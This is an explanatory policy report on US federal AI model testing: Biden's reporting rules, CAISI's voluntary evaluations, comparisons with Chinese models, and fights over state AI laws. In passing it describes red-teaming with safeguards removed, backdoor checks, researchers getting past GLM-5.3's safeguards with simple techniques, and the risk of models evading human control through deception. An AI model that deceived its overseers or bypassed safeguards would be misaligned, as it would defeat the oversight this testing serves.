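# The Trump administration's preference for voluntary AI model testing over mandatory testing

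## From Biden's reporting rules to the creation of CAISI, 2023 to June 2025

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to let the federal government test them before release, but has declined to require it. Officials hold that government control over AI development slows American companies and threatens the country's technological lead. The administration has kept this position even as officials have become more interested in what the models can do. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, expands voluntary oversight "while stopping short of formal licensing or requiring preclearance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

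The tests at issue are pre-deployment evaluations. Before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They may check whether the model gives an untrained person usable help with a biological weapon, whether it can find and exploit flaws in software, or whether a user's prompts can get around its safeguards. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. A company can do it in-house, hire outsiders or give a government access to the model. If testers find a problem before release, the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back before users have access to the dangerous ability.

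Arguments about Trump's policy often run together four ways in which a government can deal with such models.

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing. It may grant access to a model, refuse, or pull out later without legal penalty | Test the models it gets, and give the developer its findings |
| Reporting duty | Tell the government about a model and hand over the results of its own tests | Read the reports and ask questions, without testing or approving the model |
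| Mandatory testing | Put the model through a test that a law requires before release | Enforce the test. The law may or may not also let it block the model |
| Preclearance, also called licensing | Hold the model back until the government approves it | Refuse approval and so prevent the release |

President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed reporting requirements but mostly did not impose testing requirements. A government can collect reports on AI models without testing them, and it can test them without having the power to block their release. The law firm Linklaters (2026) nevertheless wrote that the order had "imposed testing and reporting requirements", and a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes the relevant section in much the same way. This error makes Trump's repeal of the order look like a bigger change than it was.

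### What Biden's order required

The Biden administration also began with voluntary commitments. Seven leading AI companies made them in July 2023, and eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September. The companies agreed to test the security of their systems before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing. The White House presented the commitments as an interim step, calling them "an important bridge to government action".

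On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

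Companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) and how they protected the weights from theft. The reports had to include the model's results in red-team tests and what the company had done to fix any problems.

Until Commerce set a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of this kind could still be dangerous. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. At full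 speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

Section 4.2 did not give government testers access to models, set a score that models had to reach, or make companies wait for an official reply before release. Biden did assume that companies would test. The section called for results from red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST", the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. That phrase could imply a duty to test, but the testers would still have been the company's own, and until NIST wrote its guidance the order asked only for the results of tests that "the company has conducted". Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described the measure as a requirement to disclose, which fits the order better than a duty to test. When Trump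 revoked the order, he ended a reporting duty, since there was no federal testing mandate.

The most contested part of section 4.2 was its legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president take a wide range of actions for "the national defense". Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand information from companies, and agencies had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries. Prominent Republicans called its use for AI unlawful, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that an emergency statute should not be used to oversee software in peacetime. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). He pointed out that Congress had expanded "national defense" to cover matters such as critical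 infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far removed from weapons production, such as keeping natural gas flowing to California in 2000 and 2001. He thought critics could reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy but had a much weaker case against its legality. No court seems to have settled the question.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

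Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would cover the topics in Biden's order, though the bureau reserved the right to ask about others. BIS would survey biological models separately.

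BIS justified these requirements largely in terms of military supply. It argued that defense manufacturers would soon build these models into their equipment, and that the government could not tell which models were reliable or secure enough without knowing how their makers had tested them. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that complying would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees.

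Bullock read the public comments and found that none of the leading developers opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and more time to answer. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Bullock thought the rule was valuable because it could be enforced, with possible civil and criminal penalties, whereas a company under a voluntary commitment chooses what to share and when. He expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it.

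Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, a list of completed actions from the White House office that reviews regulations, has nine Commerce entries for fiscal year 2025, and the AI rule is not among them. That is weak evidence, since an agency can let a proposal lapse without completing any action. Commerce probably dropped the proposal once the order behind it was revoked. If so, the reporting duty that Trump ended had produced one completed survey and a proposal for more.

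### The AI Safety Institute and its first agreements

Government testing developed separately from the reporting rules and was voluntary from the start. After Biden's order, Commerce set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. The institute was not a regulator. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* called the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

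Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the company would jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model and no power for the institute to delay a model's release.

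By the end of 2024, under the Biden administration, BIS could require companies to submit reports, and the AI Safety Institute could test models if their developers agreed. Trump's first moves on AI targeted the reporting requirements.

### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's order was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked. The opening section of Trump's order is about diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and contains no reason related to AI.

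Trump gave his reasons for the repeal on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A White House letter to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 confirms that the earlier order repealed Biden's, though people often credit this second order, as the White House's own fact sheet did. Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also gave officials 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan.

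In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and said that his requirements would stifle innovation. It did not identify those requirements. The charge is hard to reconcile with section 4.2, which meant 5,000 hours of form-filling spread over some of the richest companies in the world, none of which had objected in principle. It is more persuasive as a worry that reporting would lead to further regulation. BIS could have widened its questions at will, and Bullock, who favored the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models".

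### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's statement (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He promised to free innovators from "these standards" and, in the next sentence, to keep their systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentary published the following day, called this language somewhat contradictory.

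The new name dropped the word "safety", and the stated purpose shifted toward working with industry. CAISI was to be companies' "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and to help them develop voluntary standards. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also expanded its international role, asking it to assess adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence, and to track the state of international competition.

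The clearest change was in the attitude to foreign rules. In his order, Biden sought to promote "common approaches to shared challenges" with other nations, while Lutnick wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Much of the working arrangement stayed in place. CAISI remained inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. Lutnick announced no staff cuts or transfers and did not cancel the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The tasks he listed for the new center included making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security.

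Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the renamed body would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing safety evaluations. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao, in a second commentary in July, saw a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward a policy that put innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". Lutnick had presented the change as an end to censorship and regulation in the name of national security.

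The critics are more convincing on the range of risks. Lutnick's examples omit evasion of human control, which Biden's order had named alongside weapons and hacking. A tester can demonstrate today that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to demonstrate that some later model would deceive the people overseeing it. The words "such as" still leave CAISI room to study evasion. MacKenzie's reading is more convincing on the power to test. Neither the AI Safety Institute nor CAISI could make a company hand over a model, and the further agreements CAISI would sign in May 2026 were also voluntary.

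## The AI Action Plan, the race with China and how CAISI tests models

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January 2025, and it came out on 23 July, seven weeks after Lutnick announced the creation of CAISI. The White House (2025) counted more than 90 policy actions in the plan, on subjects from data centers to exports. One short section set out how the government should test frontier models.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, such as cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It asked CAISI to evaluate American frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also asked CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and foreign systems, and to examine foreign adversaries'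 models for hidden behavior, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. IAPS, a research institute, noted that the plan also recommended that various agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects.

The plan justified testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its models are an early sign of what adversaries will soon have. This reason does not depend on distrust of American companies. But the plan did not require any developer to take part. It only makes recommendations to federal agencies, and the section on testing is worded as a request for cooperation. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out this section for praise but expected the plan's value to depend on how agencies carried it out.

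### How CAISI tests an American model

Testing starts with an agreement between CAISI and the developer. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but NIST did not disclose which terms had changed. In total, five companies had announced agreements.

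The company then gives CAISI access to a model, often before its public release. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Commercial models are usually trained to refuse certain requests, and separate software screens their inputs and outputs. Removing these safeguards lets testers measure how much help the model could give someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. Testers can also leave the safeguards on to measure how hard they are to bypass.

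Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which testers need because a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, for example, may itself be secret. Classified testing goes beyond CAISI's original job, which the House Science Committee (2026) still described in January 2026 as unclassified evaluation.

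The center's work includes building tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first such product from its partnership with the center, by then renamed CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

After testing a model, CAISI gives the developer its findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A company has an obvious interest in fixing such flaws but less interest in delaying a profitable model because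 it could give users dangerous biological information, and CAISI can only advise in either case.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not released. The figure includes tests done after release, so CAISI did not necessarily see 40 models early. NIST did not break the figure down by company or say how many releases CAISI had missed.

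The public learns little about these tests. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute published the results of a pre-deployment test it ran jointly with its British counterpart. Since the institute was renamed, the full model evaluations on NIST's list of the center's publications have all covered Chinese models, with American ones included mainly for comparison. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that officials had told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The center still published three more assessments of Chinese models by mid-September.

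### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The most recent evaluation, from 17 September 2026, covers the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at hacking.

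The report on its predecessor, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows in detail how the center tests models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI needed no agreement with the company because it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It tested American models through their makers' online services, with the screening software switched off for the tests of ability. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

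| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
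| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real problems in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench is the most relevant to national security. It uses 41 recent flaws. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, which range from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code.

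CAISI also combined results from many tests into a single scale using item response theory, a method that estimates how difficult the tasks are and how able the models are at the same time. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

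CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 was a useful correction to early claims about the model. When it came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement over its ability to match Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 do score similarly on the science questions, where every leading model scores above 90%. But GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that developers can't train on it.

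GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks for ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 on their own machines can also remove its refusals.

CAISI has a political stake in these results, since Lutnick assigned it to track competition with China. Its GLM-5.2 report still looks fair. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup, and used a prompt from the company that raised the model's mathematics scores. It also reported results that favored the model, including that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate of the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models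 on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

### The argument from the race with China

These estimates matter because the race with China is the administration's main reason for keeping tests voluntary. The argument has four premises:

1. America's lead over China in AI matters for its security.
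2. Mandatory testing would slow American developers.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. Voluntary testing gives the government what it needs to know.

In the Action Plan, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), adds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. One objection is that a lead does not protect anyone by itself, because a criminal can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one and can do more harm with a better model.

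But a lead does give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complex attacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic could use this head start because it knew what its model could do. The government needs the same knowledge to use the national lead for defense, which is an argument for some kind of testing.

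The size of the lead depends on the measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the Chinese model scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Three weeks later Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A developer's own score on one test is weaker evidence than CAISI's comparisons. A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is a lead of roughly four to eight months, with the lead in hacking at the lower end of that range.

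**How long testing takes.** Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that overly restrictive rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Whether a testing requirement would do that depends largely on how long a test takes. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, and NIST (2026) published it nine days later. CAISI assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities in about a week, with British help. Its report on GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights.

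If a law delayed every American release by 22 days, a six-month lead over China in public releases would shrink by about an eighth. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because a developer can train its next model while the government tests the current one. The developer could also keep using the new model internally. The delay would be a real commercial cost, but it would not put China ahead.

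Defenders of the current policy can fairly argue that 22 days is too optimistic for a mandatory test. CAISI could stop testing GLM-5.2 when it liked and did not have to decide whether the model was safe enough to sell. A legal requirement would bring disputes over which models it covers and what counts as a finished test. If several companies submitted models at once, a small agency might keep them waiting. These problems are much worse under preclearance. Congress could instead require a test with a fixed deadline, after which the company may release the model whatever the result. Vance's warning is a weak objection to such a rule.

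China already reviews some AI products before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. In practice, companies register such chatbots before launch. The review largely concerns political content, and the measures do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China. The review is therefore not equivalent to CAISI's tests for hacking or weapons, but it does show that a country can require a check before release and still catch up.

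At least one Chinese company has also slowed down voluntarily. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, saying it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

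American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting put limits on the development or release of AI models. For now the administration is right not to count on Chinese restraint. But that premise matters only if testing would greatly reduce America's lead, and CAISI's record suggests that it need not.

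The voluntary testing agreements give CAISI access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and a way to bring in classified expertise. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said in May 2026 that the new agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest". A company that trusts its testers may also share more than a law would require. The company benefits too, because no private firm can check its model against secret knowledge about weapons.

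The weakness of voluntary testing is that companies choose what CAISI sees. A developer that is short of time or worried about what testers might find has the most reason to decline, and its model may be the one that most needs testing. Outsiders cannot judge how often developers decline, because the government publishes neither its requests nor the refusals. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same month, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

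This premise is also in tension with the claim that mandatory testing would slow companies down. If nearly every leading developer already gives CAISI early access and enough time, a law requiring the same access would delay them very little. If some do not, the government is missing information it says it needs. An official can still oppose a mandate for fear that a later government would turn it into preclearance. That is a serious worry about American politics, but it has little to do with how fast China is moving.

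## Attempts to pause or override state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Because federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, the only binding rules written specifically for the developers of these models are state laws. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, only CAISI's voluntary tests and the companies' own promises would remain. Republicans in Congress, with the administration's support, have tried to suspend or override state AI laws since May 2025, but as of December 2026 Congress has passed none of their proposals.

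The proposals have taken two legal forms. Preemption replaces state law with federal law. A moratorium only stops states from using their powers for a set time and need not create a federal rule, as the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explained.

### What the state frontier laws require

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which it amended in 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

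The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden used. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days for most reports, and New York allows 72 hours.

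| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
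| Government testing before release | No | No | No |

None of the three laws requires government testing before release, gives a state agency access to unreleased models, or makes companies wait for state approval. The laws do make a company's promises enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, it breaks the law by skipping the test. Under CAISI's agreements, a company can back out of testing without penalty.

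*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The approach has some support on the right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

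Lawyers describe the Illinois audit differently. DLA Piper describes audits of AI models, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says an independent third party must audit the developer's compliance with the act each year. If the second description is right, an auditor could complete the audit by checking records, without testing the model for dangerous abilities. Illinois also requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This gives developers a reason to use outside evaluators but does not require them to.

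### Two defeats in Congress in 2025

None of these laws was in force when Congress first considered blocking state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Republican leaders used the budget bill because the Senate can pass it by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to concern federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. States could avoid the moratorium by turning the money down.

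The moratorium split the Republican Party. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, voted for removal once they knew they had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition.

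The second attempt came that autumn. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) traced this demand through the bills that followed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to attach preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, planned to spend $10 million on a three-week campaign in support. Its talking points accepted the need for a federal framework, but Leicht pointed out in *The Night Before Preemption* that the group had not proposed any text for one.

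The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the Institute for Law & AI thought the attempt to attach preemption to it was unlikely to succeed. *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025) reported that state politicians from both parties were already objecting. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told Whitford that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that both attempts failed because Scalise and Cruz had asked Congress to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard.

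### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that state laws created "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", forced ideological bias into AI models and regulated business beyond state borders.

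An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot void a state law. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, state law gives way to the Constitution itself, to federal statutes and treaties, and to regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said in the week Trump signed the order that Congress could preempt the states but the president could not. State AI laws therefore stayed in force, and Trump had to look for officials who could weaken them by other means.

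Trump told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force. Trump asked it to include any law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs or that forces developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure criterion matters most for frontier models, because SB 53 and its successors mainly require companies to publish and report information.

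States with laws on the list would lose access to any federal broadband grant money left over after they have paid for building networks. Trump applied this penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a court might find that it goes further than Congress permitted. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could in principle displace state laws on frontier AI without a vote in Congress. But Congress created the commission to regulate communications, and its authority over AI safety is doubtful. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. That theory fits laws against discrimination much better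 than laws on safety reports.

The order also barred the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress from overriding state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to that legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one.

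The order did little to deter the states. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI laws, though these were more targeted than the bills governors had earlier vetoed as too burdensome. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law the following month.

### The lawsuits over state laws

The administration's main court case concerns a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, arguing, among other things, that the law violated the company's freedom of speech and that an exemption for efforts to increase diversity amounted to discrimination.

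The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The judge let it join because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to intervene in important equal protection cases. The government is unlikely to be able to use this right against the frontier laws, which do not treat people differently by race or sex. It would need another ground, such as free speech or interstate commerce.

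On 27 April a magistrate judge, acting on a joint request from the parties in *xAI v. Weiser*, barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law or any replacement passed that session. The ban lasts until 14 days after the court decides xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. As of mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case showed no such motion, and no judge had ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

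Colorado repealed its original AI Act on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the old law never took effect and that the new one is narrower and starts on 1 January 2027. The state's rules were still in draft in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The new law will therefore probably take effect while the court still bars the attorney general from enforcing it.

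The administration can fairly count the pause as a success. The lawsuit's role in the repeal of Colorado's law is less clear, because the parties told the court in April that legislators might replace the law anyway. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still cited the law two months after the state had repealed it.

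In Minnesota, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend the ban (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). His main reasons were that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case will decide whether a state may require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers.

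### The proposals of 2026

The order had also promised Congress a draft national policy, and the White House released its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. In *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg presented the framework and the task force as parts of one campaign against state regulation. The framework is a recommendation that Congress has not enacted.

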